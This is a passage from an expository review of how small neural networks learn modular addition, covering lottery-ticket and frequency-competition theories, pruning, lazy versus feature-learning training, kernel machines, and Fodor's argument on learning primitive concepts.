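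Nanda and colleagues favored the lottery explanation. They had trained a small transformer on random sequences with one repeated stretch. The previous item in such a sequence gives no information about the next one, so the first head could not have been useful by itself, yet the circuit still formed. This counts against a purely stepwise explanation. A random walk also seemed unlikely to find such a complicated circuit, and in modular addition the progress measures improve steadily before test accuracy jumps. A head that attends equally to all earlier words passes on a little information about the previous one, which could make a rough induction head slightly useful. This gives the lottery explanation a plausible starting point. Still, the team suspected that all three processes contribute.

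Most of this argument works by elimination, and we would also see steady progress if training built the circuit gradually without any head start. Neel Nanda later acknowledged in an online discussion that the evidence is fairly weak. He wrote that it is hard to distinguish a winning ticket present at initialization from one that arose by chance within the first 200 steps. His favorite evidence was Michaud's plot of an untrained embedding along its final axes, which is difficult to interpret without a control. A more direct test is to change the initial weights and see whether the outcome changes.

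### Which frequencies survive

Ding and colleagues ran such tests on networks trained on 80 percent of the pairs modulo 59. They measured a frequency's strength by summing the squared size of its waves across all 128 entries of the embedding. To isolate the embedding's influence, they drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the training pairs. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85.

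This relationship is strong, given that the initial strengths in an embedding of this width typically differ from their average by only about 9 percent. But the embedding alone does not decide the outcome. If it did, each frequency would survive in either all 50 networks or none, whereas initially strong frequencies sometimes disappeared. The correlation also overstates how well initial strength predicts a single run, because it uses survival rates, which average out the effects of the other weights and the training pairs.

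Ding and colleagues tested whether a frequency's initial strength helps cause it to survive by raising or lowering the strength of one frequency in the initial embedding and leaving the others unchanged. The frequency survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the average of the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. They also built embeddings with one strong frequency, a second at some fraction of its strength, and all the others close to zero. The strongest frequency always survived, and the second survived more often the stronger it was. Training sometimes also revived frequencies that had started near zero, which the team could not explain.

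The early change in a frequency's strength also helps predict whether it survives. Weight decay weakens all the frequencies during the first few steps, but the eventual survivors tend to weaken less. This early change depends on the whole network and the training pairs, so it can contain information that the initial embedding lacks. A linear classifier that used each frequency's strength and rate of change at step 4 distinguished survivors from the rest with 83.8 percent accuracy.

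That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will disappear is right 83 to 90 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore informative only if its data contained a much larger share of survivors. The experiments that changed a frequency's strength are better evidence.

A frequency's strength seems to matter more than its shape. Ding and colleagues also measured how closely each frequency's points resembled a circle before training, but found no clear link between this and whether the frequency survived.

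In another experiment, they trained a network normally, noted the two strongest frequencies at the end, and then retrained from the same initial embedding with all other frequencies removed. The network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with only those two circles, and its loss fell faster than in the original run. When they kept two random frequencies instead, training was harder and the network ended up with at least three circles. The original winners evidently had an advantage over an arbitrary pair. But the team needed a full training run to identify them, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have been identified beforehand.

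The number of frequencies that survive depends on weight decay and embedding width. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As weight decay increased, fewer survived. More survived in wider embeddings, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem where more species can coexist when resources are plentiful.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

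These experiments don't explain why a small initial advantage should grow. He and colleagues derived an explanation in February 2026 for a network that squares the input to each neuron and uses the same input weights for a and b. Before training, a neuron's input weights contain a wave of every frequency, and so do its output weights. For each frequency, let α and φ be the height and phase of the input wave, and β and ψ those of the output wave. The neuron's contribution peaks at the right answer if ψ = 2φ. The phase misalignment is therefore

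D = 2φ − ψ,

which we measure as the shorter distance from zero around the circle. It lies between 0 and π, or 180 degrees. A difference of 6 radians, for example, counts as a misalignment of only 0.28, because a full turn is 6.28 radians.

While all the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. He and colleagues show that lowering the loss then amounts to raising the right answer's average lead over the mean score of all the answers. We can calculate how much a neuron adds to this lead by summing over all p² pairs. Terms that mix different frequencies cancel, and each frequency contributes

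(p²/2)·α²·β·cos D.

Gradient descent changes the heights and phases in the direction that increases this quantity most steeply, which gives three equations:

dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

These equations follow the derivation in the paper's appendix. The main text has a minus sign instead of the plus in the third equation, and it defines misalignment with "max" where the proof uses "min".

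According to the first two equations, both waves grow if the misalignment is below 90 degrees and shrink if it is above. They grow fastest when the phases match exactly. The third equation shows that the misalignment always falls toward zero, unless it starts at exactly 180 degrees, and that it falls faster when the waves are larger. Growth and alignment therefore speed each other up. At any given misalignment, doubling both heights also makes each wave grow four times as fast.

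Most of the alignment happens while the waves are still fairly small. He and colleagues proved that the product sin D·α²·β stays constant during this stage. If sin D falls to a thousandth of its initial value, α²β must grow a thousandfold, which requires each height to grow only about tenfold.

Even a badly misaligned frequency can recover. Suppose its two waves start at equal heights with a misalignment of 2.5 radians, or 143 degrees. They shrink until the misalignment has fallen to 90 degrees and then start growing. By the time they return to their original heights, the misalignment is π − 2.5, or about 0.64 radians. The frequency can now grow quickly, but other frequencies in the same neuron may already be much larger.

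### A race between two frequencies

Suppose two frequencies in one neuron have waves that all start at the same height, but their misalignments are 0.1 and 1.5 radians (about 6 and 86 degrees). Their initial growth rates are proportional to cos 0.1 ≈ 0.995 and cos 1.5 ≈ 0.071, so the first frequency grows about 14 times as fast at first.

Solving the equations shows that when the first frequency's output wave has grown tenfold, the second's has roughly tripled. When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second is only about four times its original height. By then, the second frequency is also almost perfectly aligned, but it lags because it began growing later and the larger wave's growth keeps accelerating.

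He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment stays ahead throughout this stage. It dominates the others after a time roughly proportional to log p/(pκ), where κ is the starting height, with a probability that approaches 1 as p increases. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its initial heights and misalignment.

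The competition between frequencies is usually closer than in the example. Modulo 23, a neuron has 11 frequencies with random misalignments between 0 and π. On average, the smallest misalignment is about 0.26 and the next smallest is about 0.52, so the initial growth rates of those two frequencies differ by only about 12 percent.

In ordinary random weights, the heights also differ. If the weights are Gaussian, a wave's height in a single neuron typically differs from the average height by about half of that average. A tall wave can therefore beat a better-aligned one. When He and colleagues tracked all 11 frequencies in one neuron, the winner began with a relatively large height and a misalignment close to zero. They also varied the starting height and misalignment systematically and found that larger heights and smaller misalignments both led to larger waves after the same amount of training.

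### The same competition in other groups

A second paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), extended the theory to every finite group. The counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation, a group representation that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The order of the two inputs matters in some groups, so the network has separate weights for each input. The analysis separates the overall size of each neuron's weights from their direction (their relative proportions) and first follows only the direction.

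From a random start, the direction of each neuron's weights converges with probability 1 to a single irreducible representation and its mirror image, so neurons don't need special starting weights to specialize. To prove this, He and colleagues define a quantity that rises during training, which plays the same role as α²·β·cos D, and identify every point where training could come to rest. For each resting point other than the desired ones, either the slightest disturbance can move the weights away or only a negligible set of starting weights leads there.

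The initial weights affect which representation each neuron learns. For groups in which order doesn't matter, including modular addition, He and colleagues proved that the initially dominant representation wins with probability 1, while the others become exponentially weaker. Before the random weights are drawn, every representation has the same chance of winning, except the trivial one, which treats all elements alike.

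In other groups, such as S5, an initial lead may not be enough, as the experiments of Jeong and colleagues showed.

### Where the proofs stop applying

Both papers assume that the neurons square their inputs and that the training data include every pair. The equations for competing frequencies also require small weights. Because no pairs are left out of training, the network can't memorize the training set and still fail on unseen pairs, so the proofs describe how frequencies compete but don't cover grokking.

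Squaring simplifies the proofs but often works badly in practice. He and colleagues found that a few neurons with well-aligned initial phases can grow so quickly that they dominate the output and the rest remain underdeveloped. ReLU networks train more reliably, but their frequencies are not fully independent. A ReLU neuron that starts with only frequency k develops small input waves at 3k and 5k and small output waves at frequencies such as 2k and 3k, though k still dominates. The theory predicts that this leakage weakens with the square of the multiple, so at 3k it is about a ninth as strong as the push on k.

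Leaving out some pairs causes another kind of interference, because the terms that mix different frequencies cancel exactly only if the sum includes every pair. He and colleagues describe the result as a perturbed lottery. In their grokking run, which used 75 percent of the table, the leading frequencies kept aligning after the network had memorized the training pairs. The competition seems to continue despite the interference, but the proof no longer guarantees that the frequency favored at the start will win.

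In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, some frequencies returned even after being set to exactly zero in the embedding. This also seems to conflict with the equations, because if α is exactly zero, both dα/dt and dβ/dt are zero and the frequency can never grow. A frequency that starts close to zero poses no problem, because a tiny input wave can grow exponentially if the corresponding output wave has an ordinary size.

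This doesn't refute the proof, because the network was different. It had two hidden layers, received the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum, and trained on only 80 percent of the pairs. The missing pairs alone could let strong frequencies leak into absent ones.

Ding and colleagues also found signs that circles affect one another. Linear equations in which each circle's growth depends on the strengths of some of the others closely reproduced the changes in strength during the first 1,000 steps. Some pairs of circles appeared to strengthen each other and others to compete. When the team kept only one circle from a network's embedding, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was almost zero. A frequency's usefulness can therefore depend on which others are present, whereas in the equations of He and colleagues each frequency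 develops independently.

The initial weights can decide which frequency wins in a neuron without deciding which frequencies survive in the network. Modulo 23, the networks of He and colleagues use all 11 frequencies, so the initial weights decide only which neurons use each one.

If frequencies competed independently in each of the 512 neurons of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, each of the 56 frequencies would end up with about nine neurons. Yet the network relied on only five frequencies, so something must have made its neurons converge on the same few. The shared embedding is a likely reason, because strengthening a frequency there benefits every neuron that uses it, while weight decay penalizes maintaining many frequencies. This would also explain why a frequency's initial strength in the embedding predicts whether it survives in the networks of Ding and colleagues.

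### Choosing a winner and containing a circuit

In an online account of their February paper, He and colleagues write that the final network is "entirely determined by the random initialization". In one sense, this is true of any training run with fixed data and no further randomness, even if the initial weights don't already contain the representation that the network learns. The more substantial finding is that simple measurements of the initial weights can predict which frequency will win in a neuron.

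The training pairs, not the initial weights, determine that the competition is between the waves used in modular addition. Random weights don't favor the usual order of the numbers over a scrambled one, so they contain equally good lottery tickets for an addition table with shuffled labels.

Still, the initial weights can contain pieces that are close to the finished form. The best-aligned frequency in a neuron starts on average only about 15 degrees from perfect alignment modulo 23, and about 3 degrees modulo 113. With that frequency's waves alone, the neuron would already contribute a weak but nearly correct signal. In the untrained neuron, however, those waves are mixed with the waves of 10 other frequencies modulo 23, or 55 modulo 113, and most of these are badly misaligned.

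## Can the solution be reached by pruning alone, or without learning features?

Pruning (deleting weights) can make a network that has memorized its training pairs answer most unseen pairs correctly, without changing the remaining weights. But that network has already been trained, and the pruning procedure learns from the training pairs which weights to delete. A network that keeps its random starting features can also memorize the training pairs, but its loss on the whole table provably stays high unless it is trained on a fixed share of the table. Fixed features seem to be enough only if someone supplies suitable ones.

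### Subnetworks from a grokked network

A lottery ticket is a small part of a randomly initialized network that can learn a task well by itself. To find one, researchers train the full network, delete the weights that ended up smallest, and reset the others to their initial values.

Minegishi and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 67 on 40 percent of the 2,211 pairs, or about 880. They extracted a ticket every 2,000 epochs, by default deleting 60 percent of the weights. By epoch 25,000 the full network had generalized. Tickets extracted after that generalized to the unseen pairs almost as soon as they learned the training pairs. Earlier tickets never fully generalized, and their accuracy corresponded to that of the full network at the time of pruning. Late tickets also shortened the delay before generalization in a transformer and on other arithmetic tasks.

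A ticket's smaller weight norm doesn't explain its speed, since full networks scaled down to the same norm generalized much later. To test whether having fewer weights makes a ticket faster, Minegishi and colleagues pruned networks to the ticket's size before training, using three established methods and random deletion. These networks did worse than the unpruned one. The researchers conclude that the ticket's structure explains its speed.

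"Structure" could mean the pattern of surviving connections or the match between that pattern and the initial weights. Applying the same pattern to fresh random weights could separate the two. If the new network learned equally fast, the original initial weights would have contributed little.

The reset removes what training did to the surviving weights, but it keeps the list of which weights survived. The embedding and the neurons' input weights number 57,500, and specifying which 60 percent of them to delete takes about 55,800 bits. The answers to all the training pairs take only about 5,400 bits, so the list could store every answer ten times over, although there is no evidence that it does.

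The ticket also has to learn its representation through training. Its input weights look random at epoch 0 but have become periodic by epoch 2,000, much sooner than the full network's. A late ticket thus makes the periodic representation much easier to learn.

### Pruning without changing the weights

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorized its training pairs and pruned it with edge-popup. This method gives every weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, using gradients to adjust the scores instead of the weights. The table compares the network's average test accuracy under edge-popup, ordinary training with weight decay, and both together.

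| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning only | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Pruning alone reached 92 percent accuracy, which shows that a memorizing network can contain most of what it needs to generalize. The data include each pair in only one order, so the network can't have scored well by reusing a memorized answer to 6 + 3 for 3 + 6. Ordinary training was more accurate than pruning from epoch 1,000 on, and pruning's earlier lead is uncertain because results at epoch 600 varied widely between runs.

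The experiment is weaker evidence about the random starting weights, because the memorizing network had already been trained. He and colleagues found that, in a similar network, single frequencies can begin to stand out in many neurons by the end of memorization, so pruning may have exposed waves that training had already begun to form. Starting edge-popup from untrained weights would be a better test of what is present at initialization. Ramanujan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and, as Minegishi and colleagues note, showed that it can find subnetworks that perform well without any change to the weights.

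Even if pruning untrained weights succeeded, the result would be hard to interpret, because deletion can create a wave. Suppose we have 67 random numbers, one for each input, and compare them with a cosine of some frequency. On average, the cosine accounts for 1/67, or about 1.5 percent, of their squared size. If we set to zero every number whose sign differs from the cosine's, the cosine accounts for about 26 percent of what remains. The surviving numbers are unchanged, so most of this wave comes from our choice of which numbers to delete. The same method would work for a cosine over the inputs in scrambled order. In edge-popup, the training pairs guide which weights are deleted, so the resulting pattern comes partly from the data.

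### Training with fixed features

Deleting weights changes a network's features. In the lazy regime, by contrast, training leaves the features almost as they were at initialization and changes only how the network combines them. Training that changes the features is called feature learning.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give the standard definition. Let f(w, x) be the network's output for input x with weights w, and let w₀ be the starting weights. In the lazy regime,

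f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for input x at the start of training, and these values are the network's fixed features. The output depends linearly on the weights, though it can still depend on the input in complicated ways.

Training is lazy if tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. For example, if we multiply a network's output by 1,000, each weight has to move only a thousandth as far to produce the same change in the output, so the features hardly change. Making the network very wide or starting with large weights has a similar effect.

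A lazy network in effect answers by comparing a new input with the training examples. Apart from its starting output, its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, where the similarity of two inputs is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′).

Researchers call this function the neural tangent kernel, and they call methods that predict from a similarity function chosen in advance kernel methods.

These similarities are misleading for modular addition. The one-hot inputs don't indicate which numbers are close together, so in a very wide network with separate inputs for a and b, the similarity of two pairs depends only on whether they share a, b or both. For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 equals 2. The most similar training pairs have 3 as the first number or 6 as the second, but none of them has the answer 2, because each answer occurs only once in every row and column of the addition table.

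This is consistent with Zhong and Andreas's finding that their partly random transformers stayed at chance level on unseen pairs when only the output weights were trainable.

### How much data lazy training needs

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, used a symmetry to prove a general limit on such methods. Relabeling the values of a, b and c at random turns the addition table into a different-looking one, but both tables are equally difficult for a network with one-hot inputs and independent random weights. Any kernel method with this symmetry must therefore do equally well, on average, on every relabeled table.

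With n training examples, a kernel method's predictions can vary in only n independent directions, which are fixed before the answers are used. If the task is to judge whether a triple (a, b, c) is correct, there are p³ triples, and the relabeled tables spread evenly over roughly p³ directions. On average, n directions can therefore capture only about n/p³ of the target, which is too little when there are few examples.

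Mohamadi and colleagues stated the result for this version of the task, which they call regression, and for classification, the usual version, in which the network chooses an answer for a pair of numbers. They compared the limit with the amount of data needed by networks that fit every training example and whose largest weight is small.

| Version | Possible examples | Lazy training needs at least | Small-weight solutions need about |
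|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ triples | C·p³ | p² |
| Classification | p² pairs | C·p² | p^(5/3) |

C is a constant that doesn't depend on p, and the last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With fewer than C·p² pairs, a lazy classifier's expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640, or 21 percent of the table. If p grows tenfold, this share falls by more than half, while the share that lazy training needs stays the same.

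Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide lazy network can fit its training examples perfectly. Such a network can therefore memorize the training set while generalizing poorly, as networks do in the first phase of grokking.

But the theorem limits squared error, not accuracy. A network that always scores the right answer just 0.01 higher than all the others is always correct, yet its squared error is almost as large as if it had output zero. Mohamadi and colleagues expect a similar limit to hold for accuracy but leave the proof to future work. So the theorem doesn't rule out a lazy network that answers every pair correctly after training on a small share of the table.

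Mohamadi and colleagues built a small-weight solution by hand from waves and proved that every small-weight solution generalizes with enough data. They did not prove that gradient descent finds one, but it did in their experiments when they added a slight penalty on the largest weight.

### From lazy training to feature learning

If networks start out lazy and learn features later, that would explain both the early memorization and the delay before generalization. Kumar and colleagues tested this idea by multiplying a network's output by a factor α, which controls how lazy training is. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, lowering α shortened the delay until it disappeared, and raising α lengthened it.

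Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking in a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Its weight norm grew during training, so shrinking weights can't be the general cause of grokking. They suggest that large initial weights promote grokking by making training lazy. Gromov likewise found grokking without weight decay in his squaring network, which fitted its training pairs before periodic weights had formed.

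Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, worked out when the transition happens if the initial weights are large and weight decay is small. Early in training, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their proportions. If they start at α times some standard size, then after time t they have shrunk to about

α·e^(−λt)

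times that size, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Training stays lazy while this factor is large. The factor reaches 1 at t = (ln α)/λ, so raising α from 10 to 100 doubles the wait, as does halving λ. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for very large α, the network behaves like a kernel method until shortly before this time and has left the lazy regime shortly after it.

The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, but Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ReLU network trained on 40 percent of the table modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100 percent within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten times as many. Larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalized, but gradually.

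Leaving the lazy regime doesn't always improve generalization. Lyu and colleagues constructed a different task on which a network first classified all test examples correctly and later suddenly became much worse. The effect of the later phase depends on whether the solutions it favors suit the task.

Mohamadi and colleagues looked for the transition directly by measuring how much the neural tangent kernel changed during training. In both two-layer networks and one-layer transformers, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. This shows that the features changed late, but *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that such measurements don't identify what caused the change.

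*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proposes an answer for two-layer networks. At first, the output weights fit the training data using the hidden layer's random features, while the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is mostly noise. Weight decay keeps the fit from being perfect, and the small remaining error contains information about the right answers. This error then changes the hidden layer. In an experiment modulo 71, a network trained on 40 percent of the table grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

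In this second stage, each neuron changes independently so as to increase an energy,

E = ½ Σ_c [Σ over training pairs with answer c of (activity − average activity)]².

The energy is high if the neuron responds differently to pairs with different answers. Tian proved that for modular addition with an odd modulus, squaring neurons and training data that cover the full table, every local maximum of this energy is a single-frequency wave, and all these maxima are equally high. With too little data, other maxima appear that fit the training pairs but don't generalize.

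On this account, the neurons learn waves because of the task and the training data, and each neuron's starting weights influence which wave it learns. In a third stage, neurons begin to affect one another, and the gradient shifts toward features that the network still lacks.

### Learning features without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* removes the random starting weights altogether. The experiments use a kernel machine, which predicts from similarities between inputs and normally can't learn features. To let it do so, the researchers repeat three steps:

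1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training pairs.
2. Measure how sensitive its predictions are to each direction in the input, averaged over the training pairs.
3. Stretch the inputs along the directions that matter most and shrink them along the others.

A table of numbers called the feature matrix records the stretching. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the inputs unchanged. In a run modulo 61, which used neither gradient descent nor weight decay, the machine had zero training loss at every repetition. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight repetitions and then rose sharply to 100 percent.

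In the block of the final feature matrix that links the values of a with those of b, each row repeated the row above it, shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and multiplying a wave by it gives another wave of the same frequency. The researchers proved that kernel machines that use suitable circulant matrices and are trained on the full table carry out the Fourier algorithm.

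This is strong evidence that learning modular addition doesn't require a lucky circuit in random initial weights, because the machine has no random initial weights. The block that links a and b starts as all zeros, so it contains no trace of the final pattern. The initial identity matrix weights all input directions equally, including those that correspond to waves, but it doesn't specify how to combine a with b.

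The first repetition is an ordinary kernel method that treats all symbols alike, and its accuracy is near zero, as we would expect from the similarity argument. The theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues does not cover the later repetitions, because the machine then uses the training data to change its similarity function.

The researchers also reject the lazy-to-rich transition as a general explanation of grokking. The machine's feature matrix moved steadily toward the final pattern from the first iterations, even while its test loss remained flat, so there was no lazy phase. Most of their measures also improved early in neural networks, but for addition and subtraction, the regularity of the circulant pattern improved late.

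The kernel-machine study may conflict less with Mohamadi and colleagues' results than it appears to. Mohamadi and colleagues measured how much the kernel had changed in total, while the kernel-machine study measured how closely the features resembled their final form. A small change in the right direction would barely affect the first measure but could noticeably affect the second. The networks also differed in weight decay and other training settings. The kernel-machine results show that a lazy phase isn't necessary for grokking, but many neural networks may still go through one.

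### Frozen embeddings and supplied features

Ding and colleagues found that networks can succeed with frozen random embeddings. This result does not contradict the limit on lazy training, because the hidden layers after the embedding could still learn features. The limit would apply if these layers also stayed close to their random starting values.

Fixed features can also work if they contain information about the task that one-hot inputs lack. In the kernel-machine study, ordinary kernel machines generalized without learning any features when the inputs were transformed by a circulant matrix of random numbers, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Neural networks trained on 17.5 percent of the table modulo 61 also reached 100 percent test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on one-hot inputs. Although the numbers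 were random, the shifted rows encoded the order of the symbols, which breaks the symmetry behind the theorem.

*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) found a similar effect with different embeddings modulo 113. Test accuracy rose gradually when the embeddings were waves or binary digits, but only after a long delay when they were one-hot vectors or came from a general language model. Binary digits indicate the order of the numbers, which helps with addition, but they didn't remove the delay for multiplication, where the useful order is that of the exponents.

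However, having a useful wave among the fixed features is not always enough for the network to generalize. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained only a linear output layer on fixed waves that depended on a and b together. The task was subtraction modulo 97, with 3,763 training pairs. One of the waves already gave the exact answer. With 1,089 waves, the network answered every test pair correctly. With 4,225 waves, its test accuracy peaked at 18.5 percent, and with still more waves it fell to 6.6 percent.

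The extra waves are unrelated to the answer over the full table, but some of them match it by chance on a limited sample, so the output layer spreads its weight over many useless waves. Longer training would not have helped at the weight decay that Kam and colleagues used, because training converges to a wrong solution. They expect that with weight decay close to zero, the network would find the right wave after a long delay.

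## Has the network learned a new primitive concept in Fodor's sense?

Fodor would probably deny that the network has learned a concept, because its waves can't serve as parts of thoughts. Still, training gives the network a new representation without the network first having to represent a hypothesis about it. This counts against Fodor's premise that learning must consist in testing hypotheses, but not against his claim that learning can't extend what a system could in principle express, because the network's architecture determines that before training begins.

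### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor set out the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and developed it in a 1980 paper on the impossibility of acquiring "more powerful" structures. The paper came out of a 1975 debate at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris, between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget over how much of the mind is innate.

Concepts, in this debate, are the building blocks of thought. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, explain that having the concept CHOCOLATE lets people think about chocolate, want it and set out to get some. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) They illustrate Fodor's argument with a typical experiment on concept learning. A participant sorts cards by whether they are "flurg", an invented word for green, and is told after each card whether she was right. If the first flurg card shows a green circle,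 she may guess that "flurg" means circular, until she is told that a red circle isn't flurg. Eventually she guesses that it means green. But to make this guess, and to notice which cards support it, she must already be able to think of things as green, so she already had the concept GREEN and has learned only what "flurg" means.

Fodor's general argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept consists in forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience.
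2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if the learner can already express it.
3. A primitive concept has no simpler concepts as parts, so a hypothesis can correctly describe it only by using the concept itself.
4. A learner who can test the right hypothesis therefore already has the concept.

It follows that no one can learn a primitive concept. At a 2005 symposium transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), Fodor said that the argument wasn't particularly original and that nearly all empiricists since Locke had assumed that primitive concepts are unlearned.

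Premise 1 is the most contested. Fodor accepted that people could acquire a concept in ways other than hypothesis testing, such as brain surgery or a blow to the head. But he counted a process as learning only if it rationally connected the experience to the resulting concept. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of someone who acquires the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan, which would not be learning. Hypothesis testing was the only process Fodor could find that provided the right connection.

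The 1980 paper applies the argument to whole systems of concepts. Suppose a child can think only in propositional logic, which joins complete statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". To learn what "every" means, the child would have to test a hypothesis such as "a statement with 'every' is true if every object fits the description". That hypothesis already uses the concept EVERY. Fodor concluded that learning can't take anyone from a weaker system to a stronger one. University of Warwick lecture notes quote the same claim from his 1975 book, where he denied that learning a new language could let anyone express more than they already could.

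Fodor's view became notorious for its conclusion that CARBURETOR is innate. That conclusion needs the further premise that most everyday concepts are primitive. His main evidence for this premise was that attempts to define these concepts fail. For example, "to paint something" doesn't mean "to cover it with paint", because an exploding paint factory can cover spectators with paint without painting them. Laurence and Margolis follow Fodor through several revisions of this definition, each with its own counterexample.

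In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor decided that he didn't need this premise. He argued that anyone who can test a hypothesis about things that are green or triangular can already think of something as green or triangular, and that this is enough for having the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. He concluded that no one can learn complex concepts either. By then he also stressed that "unlearned" need not mean "innate", a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* trace to the same book.

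The best candidate for a new primitive concept in the modular addition network is a number's position on a circle, which the trained network encodes with waves of a key frequency such as 14. The untrained network contains faint waves of this frequency, but on most philosophical accounts they don't represent anything.

### Is a wave primitive or composed?

Before training, the network's only vocabulary is its one-hot input, which amounts to 113 labels such as "this is number 17". A nativist, who holds that primitive concepts are innate, can point out that every wave is a weighted sum of these labels. Take p = 7, and let xⱼ be 1 if the input is j and 0 otherwise. The cosine wave of frequency 1 is then

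cos(2πa/7) = x₀ + 0.623·x₁ − 0.223·x₂ − 0.901·x₃ − 0.901·x₄ − 0.223·x₅ + 0.623·x₆.

If a = 3, every term except the x₃ term is zero, so the sum is −0.901. On this view, the wave resembles GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, a new combination of old concepts.

But the network never represents this definition. The seven coefficients are weights in its embedding, and no internal state stands for them. When the input is 3, the network uses only the coefficient for 3, and the later layers receive the resulting embedding without the one-hot vector. In a 1990 paper with Brian McLaughlin, Fodor held that a complex representation can't occur unless its parts occur too. Anyone who thinks BROWN COW, for example, also thinks BROWN and COW. The network's state for 3 occurs without the labels for the other six numbers, so it isn't complex in this sense.

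Shea makes a similar point in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* about NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn English text into speech sounds. During training, its hidden layer came to separate vowels from consonants. The input represented strings of letters throughout. Shea argues that the input states helped to cause the new representation, but that the network didn't define "vowel" as a complicated property of letter strings.

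Laurence and Margolis, among others, use the term "sustaining mechanism" for a mechanism that keeps a representation connected to the thing it stands for. The mechanism can use other representations without making them part of that representation's meaning. For example, a child may recognize dogs by their shape and assume that all dogs share some hidden nature. The child's new symbol then stands for dogs, not for a shape. In the modular addition network, the embedding table would be the sustaining mechanism, since it connects each input number to a position on the circle.

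The nativist's best answer is that someone can learn a concept through a definition and later stop using the definition. Someone who learns that a bachelor is an unmarried man may later use the concept without thinking about marriage, but the concept still adds nothing that the person couldn't have expressed before. Similarly, if the trained network contains no definition of its waves, that may only show how it stores them.

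Carey (2014), an opponent of Fodor's, argues in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* that learning can create primitives that the learner's earlier primitives can't define. If weighted sums count as definitions, the wave also fails this demanding test, because the formula above defines it in terms of the input labels.

That standard is generous, because any assignment of values to 113 symbols is a weighted sum of the labels, even a wave over the numbers in scrambled order. If such sums count as definitions, no encoding of the input number could be primitive, whatever the network learned. Rule and Piantadosi instead call a concept primitive for a mind if that mind doesn't define it in terms of its other concepts. By that definition, the wave is primitive for the network, even though we can write a formula for it.

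### Could the untrained network already express it?

The nativist can set aside the question of definitions and ask only what the network could have expressed before training. Papert (1980), in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, raised this question at Royaumont about the perceptron, an early learning machine. Its many detectors each take input from a small patch of a picture. A central unit multiplies their outputs by weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The machine changes the weights when it makes a mistake.

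Although no detector sees the whole picture, the perceptron can learn to tell whether there are fewer than a given number of separate blobs. This is possible because of a theorem by Euler. For blobs without holes on a square grid, one version of the theorem is

number of blobs = black squares − adjacent pairs of black squares + black two-by-two blocks.

A two-by-two blob and a separate blob of two squares contain six black squares, five adjacent pairs and one two-by-two block, and 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. A detector can check for each of these features within a tiny region, and the central unit only has to add the squares and blocks and subtract the pairs.

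Papert imagined an investigator who didn't know the theorem and wanted to know whether the idea of number was innate in the perceptron. The wiring diagram would show nothing resembling number, yet the right weights had always been possible. Papert concluded that number is innate in the perceptron in some senses and not in others, and that the question needs a more precise vocabulary.

The same is true of the modular addition network. Its architecture determines which functions it can compute, and training only chooses among them. Rule and Piantadosi reject radical nativism, but they accept that changing a neural network's weights doesn't change the range of things it could learn that way. Gromov's network, whose weights come from a formula, shows that networks of its design can add correctly without training.

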